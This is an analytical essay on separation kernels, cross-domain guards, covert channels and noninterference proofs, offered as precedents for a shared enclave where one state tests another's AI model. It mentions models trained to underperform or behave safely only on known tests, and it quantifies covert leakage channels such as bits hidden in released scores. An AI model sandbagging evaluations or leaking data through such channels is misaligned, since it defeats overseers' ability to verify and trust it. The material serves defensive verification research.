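# Separation kernels and cross-domain guards as precedents for running rival states' code in one enclave

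## The problem of shared machines and the terms used to describe it

A separation kernel is a small privileged program that divides one computer into compartments and permits only listed flows of data between them. A cross-domain guard sits between two networks of different sensitivity and inspects, alters or blocks each item that passes. Defence agencies have relied on such equipment for more than forty years to run secret and less secret work side by side. Researchers in AI verification, the study of how one state could check what another is doing with artificial intelligence, now propose a similar arrangement in which the programs on the shared machine would belong to rival governments.

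Suppose State A has built an advanced AI model and State B wants to test it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives a plausible reason: the two states have agreed to develop AI slowly, and each wants evidence that the other is doing so. State A will not share the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves, because anyone with a copy of them has the model. It also withholds its serving code, the software that loads the weights and uses them to answer questions. State B will not reveal its test questions, because State A could then train the model to underperform, or to behave safely, only on those tests, a danger that *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) singles out.

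Each of the obvious arrangements fails one side. If State B takes the weights home, State A loses control of them. If State B sends its questions to State A's servers, State A can read them and could answer with a different model. The remaining option is one protected machine that takes in the model and the test and releases only a result that both states can believe. In this arrangement, State A is the model owner and State B is the evaluator. Making sure the test measures something worth knowing is a further problem. Scher and Thiergart expect that to need long scientific work, but they regard the security side as mostly a set of narrow technical problems.

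Computer scientists met a commercial version of this problem in the early 1970s, when many customers began to share one machine. Schroeder (1972), in *Cooperation of Mutually Suspicious Subsystems in a Computer Utility*, described hardware that would let programs take part in a single computation while protecting each from the others. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who feeds private data to a proprietary program and does not trust it. The customer has wrong outputs as evidence if the program does its job badly, but generally has no evidence if it leaks the data to its owner. An evaluator whose questions have leaked faces the same lack of evidence.

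Chaum (1979) was more hopeful. In *Computer Systems Established, Maintained, and Trusted by Mutually Suspicious Groups*, he argued that organisations that distrust one another can build and repair a secure computer they all trust, provided they can agree on a workable design. For governments, reaching that agreement is most of the problem.

### No reading up, no writing down

When armed forces began using shared computers, they already had a policy of assigning clearances to people and classifications to documents. Multilevel security (MLS) means handling data of several classification levels on one system while stopping the flows that the policy forbids. Bell and LaPadula, two researchers at MITRE, a US research contractor, gave MLS its standard mathematical form in *Secure Computer Systems* (1973). They divided the contents of a computer into subjects, which are running programs acting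 for users, and objects, such as files, and gave each a classification and a set of need-to-know categories.

The US Department of Defense (1985) built the model into its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. Each security level is a pair (c, K), where c is a rank and K is a set of categories. One level dominates another when its rank is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's.

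- No reading up (the "simple security condition"): a subject may read an object only if the subject's level dominates the object's.
- No writing down (the "*-property", or star property): a subject may write to an object only if the object's level dominates the subject's.

On a machine with two levels, Secret and Unclassified, a planner's program running at Secret may open an Unclassified map and a Secret list of units, but it may save only to Secret files. A clerk's program running at Unclassified cannot open the list of units, but it may send a report up to a Secret file.

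The ban on writing down guards against the planner's software rather than the planner, who has a clearance and could presumably keep a secret. The software could be a Trojan horse, a useful program with a hidden function, such as copying whatever it reads into an Unclassified file where its author can collect it. The ban stops the copying whatever the program contains, so nobody has to inspect the program first. This is the attractive part of the military approach for two states that will not show each other their code.

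The rest of the model suits two rival states less well, because neither ranks above the other. If State A's data carries the category {A} and State B's the category {B}, at equal rank, neither level dominates. A program that runs A's model on B's questions must read both, so its level must include {A, B}. It may then write only to objects that carry both categories, which neither state has clearance to read. Applied strictly, the rules keep the test score inside the machine along with the secrets. Some component must be allowed to break the rule on writing to release the score, and the safety of the whole arrangement then depends on that component.

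### Domains and the devices between them

Military users had the same problem whenever they needed to send a harmless extract from a secret network to a less secret one. The basic term for describing their solutions is "security domain", which means a set of systems and data under one security policy and one administering authority. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (Adam, 2024), a Defense Department briefing, gives as examples SIPRNet and NIPRNet, the department's secret and unclassified networks. The requirement of one administering authority is a problem in the case of the two states. Each state is plainly a domain, but the machine they share has no single authority over it, or should have none.

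A cross-domain solution (CDS) is any controlled interface that lets people view or move data across security domains. Adam lists three types. An access solution, the most numerous type, lets someone on a secret network look at a less secret one. The user's keystrokes and mouse movements go to the less secret network and a picture of the screen comes back, but no files move. A transfer solution moves the data itself, in one direction or both, and filters it for malicious content and for things that should not leave. A multilevel solution stores labelled data of several levels in one place, typically a database, and usually needs a transfer solution alongside it to change a label. An ordinary firewall joins networks at the same level. In the United States, the National Security Agency's National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office writes the security requirements for all cross-domain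 solutions the government uses or sells to foreign militaries.

A guard is a cross-domain solution that inspects, alters or blocks each item passing between domains. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) describes an early one, the ACCAT Guard. It let messages pass freely from the low side to the high side, but a human "Security Watch Officer" viewed each message from high to low on a screen and decided whether to release it. In the two-state machine, whatever checks the score before it leaves is a guard, and both states would have to accept its decisions.

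### What everyone has to trust

The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that enforces a system's security policy. If its designers drew its boundary correctly, a hostile program outside it cannot violate the policy. The Department of Defense wanted it to be as simple as possible, because confidence in it falls as the code grows. Two rival states have a stronger reason to keep it small, since each must examine all of it without relying on the other's assurances.

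Designers have put two different kinds of program at the centre of a shared machine. One is the security kernel, which checks every access and enforces the whole policy, such as the Bell–LaPadula rules, on all the software above it. Rushby thought this was a mistake and cited the ACCAT Guard as an example. Its builders had used a security kernel that allowed data to flow only from low to high, although half the guard's work was to move messages from high to low. They therefore had to add "trusted processes" to bypass the kernel, and checking those processes took far more effort than planned.

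Rushby's alternative, the separation kernel, gives each program a partition, a compartment with its own memory, devices and processor time, and carries data between partitions only along listed channels. Software should be unable to distinguish its partition from a separate computer. The kernel has no levels or clearances. Particular components, such as a guard in its own partition, enforce any policy about what may pass. Two states could accept such a kernel without agreeing on whose secrets outrank whose, but they would still have to agree on the list of channels and on the guard.

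### Covert channels

Isolation can fail even when every program obeys the rules that the kernel checks. A covert channel is a path that carries information in violation of the security policy, and the Department of Defense recognised two kinds. In a storage channel, one program changes something that another can observe, directly or indirectly. Lampson gave the example of a file that the system refuses to open for writing while anyone is reading it. A program with only read access can open and close the file in a pattern. A second program repeatedly tries to open it for writing, and each attempt conveys one bit by succeeding or failing. In a timing channel, the sender varies its use of a shared resource, such as the processor, and the receiver measures the changes in its own response times.

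*Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes covert channels as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. A disloyal officer with a high clearance does not need them to leak secrets. They matter because of Trojan horses, code planted where its author has no access. When two states share a machine, each has to assume that the other's entire program is a Trojan horse.

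Closing every such path is seldom practical. Lampson suggested limiting the rate of leakage where it could not practically be stopped, and the Department of Defense later set numerical guidelines. It considered a rate above 100 bits per second high, since many terminals of the day ran at about that speed, and a rate below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. It also wanted systems to be able to log the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds. Reducing the leakage rate often slows the machine for legitimate users too.

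Those thresholds protect the two states very unequally. A model with a trillion weights at eight bits each holds 8 × 10¹² bits, which would take about 250,000 years to leak at 1 bit per second. But 86,400 bits can leak in a day at that rate, nearly 11,000 characters of plain text, which is enough for several dozen short test questions. The model owner also has small secrets, such as a 256-bit encryption key, which would leak in just over four minutes.

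### Who examines the system

The Orange Book graded products from D, for those that failed to qualify for a higher grade, up to A1, which required a formally verified design. The vendor gave the government's evaluators its design documents and source code. For a product in the top division, the evaluators had to devise at least 25 attacks of their own and spend three to six months on testing. Even after a product earned a good grade, a designated official had to accredit each installation for its setting. The Department of Defense published the final reports but kept its analyses of vulnerabilities inside the US government, apart from what it told the vendor. This was sensible for a single government buying for itself, but a rival government could have learned a product's grade and little about its weaknesses.

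The old grades are no longer used. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* reports that multilevel systems rarely gave their most demanding military and intelligence customers the security they wanted, and that high costs and a small market kept the technology out of commercial products.

The Common Criteria, an international standard dating from the 1990s, replaced the Orange Book and its European counterparts. It lets a government or industry group write a protection profile, a published set of security requirements for one type of product. The vendor states which requirements its product meets, a licensed laboratory examines the product, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. An evaluation assurance level (EAL), from 1 to 7, records how thorough the examination was, not how demanding the requirements were, so a high EAL may mean little if the requirements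 were weak. Member governments generally accept one another's certificates only at the lower levels.

### Enclaves and attestation

An enclave is a hardware-protected environment whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read or change. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how current enclaves work. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates for the matching public keys. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a fresh key and encrypts the enclave's memory, so an operator who inspects it finds only scrambled data. Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, of which code the enclave is running. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the code does, and then signs the set of hashes. A remote party sends its data only after checking that the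 hashes match the ones it expects.

All this holds as long as the operator and the chip's manufacturer do not work together against the user. A company renting cloud servers can reasonably assume they won't, but a state cannot if both firms answer to its rival. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing AI chips would survive a determined attack by a government, and note that Nvidia did not design its version to withstand advanced physical attacks.

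Attestation also has a narrower limit, which is that it identifies a program without assessing it. If the serving code is secret, the evaluator receives the fingerprint of code it has never read. Trask and colleagues encountered this problem in a pilot among cooperating organisations, where the evaluator agreed to proceed although nobody outside Google could inspect some of Google's code. An enclave shields its contents from the operator, but it does not by itself separate two programs inside it or check what they send out. Separation kernels and guards have done those jobs for defence agencies.

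How much the two states can learn from any of those military systems depends on four things. The first is whose code ran in the compartments and how far anyone trusted it. If a kernel has only held programs from vetted contractors, its record is weak evidence of how well it would contain code from a hostile intelligence service. The second is what the system allowed to cross, such as free text, messages in a fixed format, or a bare acknowledgement. The third is who certified the system, and whether anyone outside the certifier's government would have had grounds to believe the certificate. The fourth is what failed, whether the kernel, the guard, or the people and cables around them.

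## Rushby's separation kernel and the MILS architecture

Rushby proposed the separation kernel in 1981 because he doubted that anyone could prove the security of the systems then under construction. Proof mattered because, in tests during the 1960s and 1970s, expert teams with an ordinary user's access had broken into one system after another, usually within days. Rushby (1981), in *Verification of Secure Systems*, cited a large system that took 10 to 15 man-years and more than 250 changes to repair after one such attack, but less than one man-week to break into again.

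Designers hoped to end this cycle by proving a security kernel correct, after which nobody would have to trust the rest of the software.

### Programs that broke the kernel's rules

Ordinary services such as printing did not fit the plan. A spooler, the program that queues users' files for the printer, has to run at the highest classification because it reads files of every level. Each queued file keeps its owner's level so that the owner can check on its progress. The spooler must delete each file once it has printed, but deleting an Unclassified file from a higher level counts as writing down, which the star property forbids. Designers therefore made the spooler a "trusted process" with permission to break the rule. KSOS, the kernel beneath the ACCAT Guard, gave similar permission to the backup programs and parts of the network software.

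Proving that the kernel enforces the star property is of little use once trusted processes are allowed to bypass it. Someone then has to verify the kernel and those processes together, and Rushby pointed out that nobody had formally stated what the two together should satisfy. The proofs about the kernel itself were also incomplete, because the KSOS team verified a high-level specification but gave only "illustrative" proofs that the code matched it.

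Rushby blamed the idea of a single system-wide policy, not any particular kernel. A printing service, for example, must keep jobs separate and put the right classification on each header page, and no general rule about reading and writing covers those duties.

### One processor in place of many machines

Rushby began by imagining a system in which each user has a private, isolated machine with a dedicated line to a common file server. The file server runs a single program and is the only part that anyone must trust. A printer server can be added in the same way, with its own duties and its own proof. Building such a system from separate machines is expensive, so the separation kernel imitates it on one processor.

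The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment at Malvern, in England, had already built a working example, the Secure User Environment (SUE), for a PDP-11/34 minicomputer. It occupied about 5,000 words of memory, and its builders kept it that small by omitting features. Each program had a fixed area of memory, and each device belonged permanently to one program. The builders banned direct memory access, in which a device reads and writes memory without going through the processor, because such transfers bypass memory protection. The SUE did not schedule its programs, so each one ran until it yielded the processor.

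That last simplification relied on programs yielding voluntarily. The whole machine served one purpose, so Rushby treated a program that refused to yield as a matter of reliability, not security. It would matter much more in the two-state enclave, because the model owner's server could stall whenever a test was going badly, and the evaluator would get no result.

### The encryption device and its bypass

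The SUE's builders wanted it for devices such as an encryption unit that sits between a computer and a network. The unit has four parts, called the red, the black, the crypto and the bypass. The red receives plaintext messages from the computer and sends the body of each message to the crypto, which encrypts it and passes it to the black for transmission. The network's switches need the header to route each message, so the red sends the header to the black unencrypted, through the bypass.

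The body of a message must never reach the network in readable form. If all four functions ran as ordinary software on one processor, an examiner would have to check everything on it, including the operating system. Rushby (2008), in *Separation and Integration in MILS*, showed that much of this work is unnecessary if the parts are separate and the only routes from red to black run through the crypto and the bypass. The examiner can then ignore the red and black software, however large or hostile it is, and check only the crypto, the bypass and whatever keeps the four parts separate.

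The bypass is the harder of the two to get right, because hostile red software could split a secret file into pieces and send them through disguised as headers. Rushby's 1981 design put a small program in the bypass, called a "censor", that checks whether each item looks like a legitimate header. In 2008 he suggested passing only the destination and other essentials, and having the black side build the real header.

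Even a perfect censor lets some information leak. If red can address each packet to any of 16 valid destinations, each choice conveys four bits. At ten packets a second, hostile red software can send out 40 bits per second in well-formed headers, enough to leak a 256-bit key in under seven seconds. It can also encode information in message lengths. The censor can narrow these channels by slowing the traffic or restricting red's choices, but it cannot close them while red has any choice left. Rushby's goal for the whole device was therefore to let out "very little" information about the message bodies in readable form.

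A test score would leave the two-state enclave by the same sort of bypass. A score between 0 and 1 with three decimal places has 1,001 possible values, so a hostile program that controls it can hide about ten bits in each score. The total leak depends on how many scores the two states agree to release.

### Proof of separability

None of this works if the kernel itself opens another path from red to black. Information flow analysis, the usual method of checking for such a path, gave each variable a classification and checked which variables each operation touched. It failed on a separation kernel's simplest job, handing the processor from red to black. To do this, the kernel saves the contents of red's registers and loads black's. This leaks nothing, but the analysis rejected it because it touches both sides' data. The method also could not handle interrupts, the signals devices send to pause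 a running program.

Rushby's alternative, proof of separability, has two stages. In the first, the prover "cuts" the permitted channels. Two programs on one processor communicate through a shared object X, which one writes and the other reads. The prover replaces X with two unconnected objects, X1 for the writer and X2 for the reader. If the programs are then completely isolated, X must have been the only channel between them.

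The second stage proves the isolation. Each user of the machine has a colour c. The function Φc takes the full state s of the shared machine and returns the part that c would see on a private machine. COLOUR(s) is the user for whom the machine is working. For an operation op on the shared machine, ABOPc(op) is the matching operation on c's private one. INPUT(s, i) is the state after devices deliver input i, OUTPUT(s) is what the devices receive, and NEXTOP(s) is the next operation. EXTRACT(c, x) is c's share of an input or output x. Six conditions must hold for every colour, state, operation and input:

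1. When the machine works for c, the effect that c sees is exactly what c's private machine would produce. If COLOUR(s) = c, then Φc(op(s)) = ABOPc(op)(Φc(s)).
2. When the machine works for anyone else, c sees no change. If COLOUR(s) ≠ c, then Φc(op(s)) = Φc(s).
3. The effect of an input on c's view depends only on that view and the input. If Φc(s) = Φc(s′), then Φc(INPUT(s, i)) = Φc(INPUT(s′, i)).
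4. Other users' inputs do not affect c's view. If EXTRACT(c, i) = EXTRACT(c, i′), then Φc(INPUT(s, i)) = Φc(INPUT(s, i′)).
5. The output to c's devices depends only on c's view. If Φc(s) = Φc(s′), then EXTRACT(c, OUTPUT(s)) = EXTRACT(c, OUTPUT(s′)).
6. The next operation for c depends only on c's view. If COLOUR(s) = COLOUR(s′) = c and Φc(s) = Φc(s′), then NEXTOP(s) = NEXTOP(s′).

A kernel that failed to reload one register when switching the processor from red to black would break condition 2, because black's view would change to include a value left by red.

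The proof deliberately excludes timing channels and denial of service, as Rushby explained in *Proof of Separability* (1982). His definition of isolation compares only the changes in what a user sees, so the sequence 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 counts as equal to 1, 2, 3. A system can satisfy this definition even if one user's activity delays another's results, or if the machine stops altogether. Rushby thought a simple kernel could not prevent these problems, and he left timing channels to ad hoc measures that add noise and lower the channel's rate. An evaluator worried about questions leaking through response times would need more than this proof.

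In 1981 Rushby justified the wire-cutting stage by arguing that cutting a wire only renames a few objects, so a result about the cut machine should carry over to the real one. In *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992), he accepted that Jeremy Jacob had since found a subtle flaw in this step. The method of proving complete isolation had survived with minor corrections, but Rushby now needed a definition that covered permitted channels directly.

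### Noninterference and the go-between

He found it in noninterference, an idea that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. One partition is noninterfering with another if nothing it does affects what the other sees. For the formal version, let the machine start in state s₀ and carry out a sequence of actions α, each belonging to one partition. The partition of action a is dom(a), and u ⇝ v means that the policy lets partition u affect partition v. Every partition may affect itself. The function run(s, α) gives the state reached from s, and output(s, a) gives the result of action a in state s. Finally, purge(α, v) is α with every action deleted whose partition may not affect v. The system is secure if, for every α and a,

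output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, dom(a))), a).

Each partition must see exactly what it would have seen if the partitions barred from affecting it had done nothing.

The encryption device fails this test even when it works correctly. Its policy has four arrows: red ⇝ crypto, red ⇝ bypass, crypto ⇝ black and bypass ⇝ black. There is no arrow from red to black, so purge deletes everything red does, and black would have to behave as if the computer had never sent a message. Adding red ⇝ black would permit a direct path, which would defeat the purpose of the device.

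The policy is intransitive because red may affect the bypass and the bypass may affect black, but red may not affect black directly. Rushby proved that the transitive policies are exactly the multilevel ones, those that classification levels can express. Releasing a score only through a checker is an intransitive policy, so no set of levels can express it, which is why the Bell–LaPadula rules kept the test score from leaving the two-state machine.

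Thomas Haigh and William Young had suggested the remedy in the 1980s, which was to delete an action only if no later chain of permitted steps could carry its effect to the observer. Rushby defined the set of partitions that can still reach observer v by working backwards from the end of the sequence:

- for an empty sequence, sources(v) = {v};
- for a sequence that begins with action a and continues with α, sources is the set for α, plus dom(a) if dom(a) ⇝ w for some w in that set.

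The function ipurge deletes an action when its partition is not in the set for the sequence beginning with that action. Replacing purge with ipurge in the equation gives intransitive noninterference. Suppose red acts, the bypass acts, red acts again, and then black looks at its incoming data. ipurge keeps red's first action because the bypass could have passed its effect on to black. It deletes red's second action because the bypass did not act afterward, so black must see the same data with or without that action.

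To apply the definition to a real kernel, an engineer needs checks on single steps rather than on sequences of any length. Rushby's "unwinding theorem" supplies three such checks, and he verified its proof by computer. Here, s ~u t means that states s and t look the same to partition u, and step(s, a) is the state that follows s after action a.

- An action's result depends only on what its own partition can see: if s ~dom(a) t, then output(s, a) = output(t, a).
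- An action changes u's view in a way that depends only on what u and the acting partition can see: if s ~u t and s ~dom(a) t, then step(s, a) ~u step(t, a).
- An action by a partition that may not affect u leaves u's view alone: if dom(a) ⇝ u does not hold, then s ~u step(s, a).

The last of these closely resembles condition 2 of separability, restricted to pairs of partitions with no arrow between them. Separability covers devices and interrupts in more detail, but noninterference handles a much wider range of policies.

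Intransitive noninterference restricts the route that information takes but not its content. Once the bypass has acted, black may learn everything that red did beforehand, so a bypass that copied out whole files would satisfy the definition. Rushby noted that specifying what the bypass must do is a separate problem. The definition also concerns actions, whereas a model's weights are data in memory from the start. Von Oheimb, in *Information Flow Control Revisited*, strengthened Rushby's results and added a companion property, "nonleakage", which does not focus on whether actions are observable. Proofs of this kind now exist for real code. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, verified information-flow security for the seL4 kernel's 8,830 lines of C.

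### Boxes, arrows and shared hardware

MILS, originally short for Multiple Independent Levels of Security, turned these ideas into a general way of building systems. *An Application of the MILS Approach To Secure Information Sharing* (DeLong, Hanz and Rushby, 2009) reported MILS-like systems on the US Navy's Zumwalt-class destroyer and in the avionics of the F-35 and F-22 fighters. The approach remains in use, and the Digital Twin Consortium's *MILS Architectural Approach Whitepaper* (2024) includes a separation kernel in the MILS platform.

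A MILS designer first draws a policy architecture, a diagram with boxes for components and arrows for permitted flows, dividing the work so that the trusted boxes are few and simple. Rushby defined exactly what an arrow permits. For example, an arrow from the bypass to black lets black read only one designated area of the bypass's memory, which he called a port. If black could read the rest of that memory, it could see data from red before the censor had checked it.

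Data flows only one way along each arrow, so a receiver that is slower than its sender needs a control channel in the other direction to signal the sender to wait. That channel can also carry secrets. In the encryption device, the crypto and the bypass have to restrict what flows along these return paths as well as the main ones.

Only after drawing the diagram does the designer decide which boxes will share hardware. Sharing must not add any arrows. Done naively, as Rushby warned in *MILS Policy Architecture* (2008), it could open a direct path from red to black or blur the line between components. Designers have four means of keeping components apart:

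- Physical separation gives each component its own hardware and its own lines. It is the simplest method and seldom affordable for a whole system.
- Temporal separation lets components take turns on one machine, with a thorough cleaning in between. Military computer centres used to swap the disks, overwrite the fixed storage with zeroes as many as a thousand times and reinstall the operating system. They typically got less than 10% of the machine's normal throughput.
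- Cryptographic separation encrypts and signs each component's data. It suits storage and networks better than computation, because programs cannot easily work on encrypted data.
- Logical separation relies on software. An analyst can prove in advance that the programs on a processor do not leak to one another, or a separation kernel can keep them apart as they run.

Advance analysis requires access to every program on the processor, so two states that withhold their code cannot use it. Rushby recommended a separation kernel for this situation, where some of the programs are unknown or untrusted. He estimated that such a kernel needs only a few thousand lines of code. He also warned that one partition can signal to another through the processor's caches or temperature, or by when it gives up the processor. The two states could avoid many of these problems by mixing methods, since MILS allows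 State A's server and State B's test program to run on separate processors.

Any component that enforces a policy in a MILS system must meet four requirements, which Rockwell Collins (2004), an avionics company, listed under the acronym NEAT. It must be non-bypassable, so that red can reach black only through the censor. It must be evaluatable, meaning small and simple enough for someone to examine completely. It must be always invoked, so that the censor checks every header, not just the first in a series. And it must be tamperproof, so that red cannot alter the censor's code. A US Air Force panel had asked for much the same in 1972.

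### Where the guard stands

DeLong and colleagues worked through a case in which the air forces of several allied countries trained together on a shared system. Each aircraft carried a pod that exchanged real and simulated combat data by radio. Some of the data was for American crews only, and some could go to allies in a less precise form. The training software had hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and nobody could realistically verify it.

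DeLong and colleagues rejected a proposal to put a guard between this software and each of four encrypted radio networks, to delete or blur sensitive fields in outgoing data. The guard would have had to rely on the software's own labels, so the design still required trusting the program the guard was meant to check. It also could not determine which sources had gone into a given figure. Blurring an enemy aircraft's position would not help if detecting the aircraft at all revealed what a secret sensor could do.

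They preferred to filter the data before the training software received it. A separation kernel would run four copies of the software, each given only the data its network was allowed to have, so a hostile copy would have nothing to leak. The design still relied on the aircraft's main flight software to label data correctly, but that software changed little and went through rigorous testing.

The two states can borrow only part of this. The model has to read the questions to answer them, and the scoring program has to read the answers, so no earlier filter can remove the secrets. Their guard must sit at the exit, where DeLong and colleagues thought it unsafe. This matters less if the only output is a short number in a fixed format, because both states can count how many bits it could leak without knowing how the program produced it.

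### The dispute with security kernels

Supporters of security kernels replied that separation alone does not enforce a multilevel policy. *Analysis of Three Multilevel Security Architectures* (Levin, Irvine and colleagues, 2007) describes MILS as a kernel that keeps partitions apart and a trusted program in one partition that controls all traffic between the others. That program can read and write everywhere, so an error in it could expose every partition. It looks much like the trusted process that Rushby had set out to eliminate. His own examples avoid this problem by giving each trusted component a narrow task and few connections, but the kernel cannot force a designer to limit components this way.

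Levin and colleagues proposed a least-privilege separation kernel, based on the NSA's protection profile for separation kernels. A basic kernel has one table of permitted flows between partitions and treats all programs in a partition alike. The least-privilege version adds a table for individual programs and resources, such as files. In the strict form they preferred, a program may read or write a resource only if both tables allow it. For example, if the evaluator's partition contains a test runner and a logging program, the kernel can allow only the runner to write to the guard, so an attacker who takes over the logging program still can't send data out.

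The profile also required each configuration to identify a one-directional ordering of flows that represents the strict multilevel policy. Any program that can send data against that order counts as trusted. This would show the two states that they must both examine the program that releases the score, because the score flows outward while weights and questions flow inward. Levin and colleagues judged that the least-privilege design and the older security kernel both gave better assurance than MILS, though they were introducing the least-privilege design themselves.

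A more hostile criticism comes from Aesec, which sells a competing security kernel. Its *Operating System Security Advantages of GEMSOS Security Kernel Over Other Kernels* (2017) argues that a system with no overall policy enforcer needs a fresh evaluation for every application and every combination of applications. Aesec also cites at least half a dozen security kernels that ran for years against hostile states without a reported security patch. This is weak evidence that they were secure, because the owners and attackers of such systems both keep quiet.

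Its point about repeated evaluation is partly right, because a change to a trusted component or to the arrows requires new analysis. But the purpose of MILS is to let untrusted components change freely, so State A could update its serving code without a new proof as long as the arrows around it stayed the same. An overall enforcer also needs an overall policy. That may be an advantage for a single defence ministry, but two rival states would have to negotiate the policy before they could begin.

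### Whether sound parts make a sound whole

MILS depends on buying or building parts separately, proving each one sound and combining the results. Rushby called this a radical step for any certification system. Complex systems often fail through unexpected interactions between parts that each work correctly, so the US aviation regulator certifies only whole aircraft, engines and propellers. The Common Criteria did not approve combining separate evaluations either.

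At the policy level, Rushby has each trusted component guarantee a property on the condition that its surroundings ensure another. For example, component A guarantees P if its surroundings ensure Q, and component B guarantees Q if its surroundings ensure P. Under suitable assumptions, the two together guarantee both. At the hardware level, each shared resource must reproduce its portion of the diagram faithfully even when the programs using it are malicious. Several such resources must still do so in combination, a requirement Rushby called additive composability.

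Much of this was still a plan. Rushby left the mathematics to later reports, and he considered the 2008 paper unfinished and did not release it himself until 2021. Two systems that each satisfy noninterference may violate it when joined, and he pointed to a reformulation by Ron van der Meyden as a likely way around the problem. He thought an informal argument could support an evaluation at about EAL 4 or 5, and that anything higher would need formal proof. He expected that proof to be challenging for the encryption device, particularly if it had to quantify the leakage through the bypass.

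The most important of the "suitable assumptions" is that components affect one another only through the arrows. A signal sent through a shared cache violates this assumption, and the violation would not show up in the separate proofs of the trusted components.

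## INTEGRITY-178B and the rise and end of US separation-kernel certification

By 2005, US weapons programmes were asking the NSA how to use separation kernels. Until then, military systems that held data at several classification levels on one processor, mainly in aircraft, had used custom operating systems. Commercial suppliers were starting to offer kernels that could do the same job and save size, weight and power. A six-person team answered in December 2005 with the NSA's *Information Assurance Guidance for Systems Based on a Security Real-Time Operating System* (SSE-100-1).

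The guidance covers the system around the kernel. The team assumed the kernel itself was "good", meaning it had passed a suitable security evaluation, although the protection profile for such an evaluation was still a draft. Over the next six years the agency finished the profile, approved a product called INTEGRITY-178B under it, and then withdrew the profile.

### Four scenarios

The team described four typical systems. In the table below, SCI is Sensitive Compartmented Information, a category of closely held intelligence, and JWICS is a network that carries it.

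| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical risk | Low | Low | High | High |
| Users | US, cleared to Secret | US and foreign, from uncleared to Top Secret | US and foreign, from uncleared to Secret | US and foreign, from uncleared to Top Secret/SCI |
| Data on one processor | Unclassified to Secret | Unclassified to Top Secret | Unclassified to Secret | Unclassified to Top Secret/SCI |
| Networks | Limited links, such as GPS | Limited links, such as GPS | NIPRNet and SIPRNet | NIPRNet, SIPRNet and JWICS |
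| Software and data | Custom programs, fixed formats | Custom programs, fixed formats | Common programs, open formats | Common programs, open formats |
| Assurance for the kernel | Medium robustness | High robustness | High robustness | Not recommended |
| Covert-channel analysis | Not necessary | Systematic, especially around cryptography | Systematic | Not recommended |

"Robustness" is a US military term that combines the strength of a protection with confidence that it works. Basic robustness means good commercial practice, medium adds further safeguards, and high is the most stringent. Physical risk is the chance that an unauthorised person gets hold of the machine. A fighter aircraft counts as low risk because guards protect it on the ground, while a ground combat vehicle counts as high risk because an enemy could overrun it. This scale assumes agreement on who is unauthorised. If State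 A houses the two-state enclave in its own building, the physical risk is low for State A but high for State B.

Scenario D puts Top Secret intelligence on the same processor as software that communicates with the Internet. NSA "highly recommended" that developers not build it. Anyone on the Internet could subvert the unclassified software, and in several places only one high-robustness component would protect the most sensitive US information from the most capable adversaries. Hardware failures or mistakes in integrating the components could also expose the information. The team thought that adequate protection would have to exceed high robustness and would probably be impractical, so it told developers to redesign such systems as combinations of the other three scenarios.

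The two-state enclave does not need an Internet connection, which removes one of the main dangers in Scenario D. It is worse in other respects, because the capable adversary supplies one of the programs. If only a single kernel separates that program from the model's weights, the design has the weakness that led the NSA to reject Scenario D.

### A foreign user in Scenario B

Scenario B comes closest to a machine that two governments share. In the team's example, a system combines sensor readings, GPS positions and stored mission data into one picture of its surroundings. An American user sees the full Top Secret picture, while an ally's user, cleared to Top Secret by their own government, sees a version with some information removed. NSA treated the two versions as different security levels because the clearances came from different countries.

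The picture passes through three partitions on its way to the ally:

1. A filter on the American side does part of the work of removing what the ally may not see.
2. A guard verifies that the filtering took place.
3. A second filter, on the releasable side, does the rest and sends the result to the display.

Anything the ally types travels back in reverse order through the same partitions, which check that it is harmless. Two-way traffic is more dangerous than one-way traffic because an attacker could send malicious code in and then use it to send secrets out.

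The team expected some guards to be too large and complex for a high-robustness evaluation. It therefore accepted medium robustness for each of the three partitions, as long as they were unlikely to share a flaw and an attacker would have to defeat all of them. It compared this to triple DES, which applies an ageing cipher three times. The team asked for high robustness in the software that drives the display, because that software handles both versions of the picture and its failure alone could show the ally everything. Designers could consider how far they trusted a particular ally, but the team recommended at least medium robustness even for the closest.

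Two rival states could adopt the layered design and write one filter each, which would make a shared flaw less likely. But the NSA's three partitions all served one government. A filter written by State A could alter scores unfavorable to State A, or leak information to it by blocking some scores and not others, so State B would have to examine the filter anyway.

The bigger difference is that in the enclave, the foreign party runs its own program beside the secrets. In Scenario B, the foreign user only looks at a screen and enters data, and the programs are custom ones written in-house or under contract.

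### The hardware around the kernel

Much of the guidance deals with hardware that could get around a sound kernel. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data, and partitions on one processor take turns filling it. NSA advised using a cache only if it had been on during the kernel's evaluation. The team worried that two partitions could use the cache as a covert channel, though it did not think one partition could read what another had left there. The kernel could close the channel by emptying the cache at every switch between partitions, but this might slow the system significantly.

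Direct memory access (DMA) is another way around a kernel, since a malicious network card could use it to reach memory directly. The builders of the early British kernel at Malvern had banned it. The NSA team wanted any device that uses DMA to pass an evaluation as strict as the kernel's. Alternatively, a separate mechanism could confine the device to certain addresses. Basic robustness might then be enough for the device, but the mechanism would need the stricter evaluation. Such strict evaluation would be a serious burden for the two-state enclave, because the accelerator chips that run large AI models use DMA and are far more complicated than a network card.

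The guidance does not cover multicore processors. The kernels it covers run one partition at a time, but a multicore processor can run several at once while they share caches and other hardware. The team noted that such processors were becoming popular and left them to a later effort. A modern AI server has many cores, so the guidance does not directly apply to it.

The team also warned about parts that enforce no policy but could still defeat one. Its example was the Ethernet switch that carries packets between processors. A malicious switch could copy a Secret packet and change the source address so that the copy seemed to come from an unclassified program. The receiving processor would apply its rules correctly and send the copy on to the Internet. If the sender signs each packet, the receiver can detect the change.

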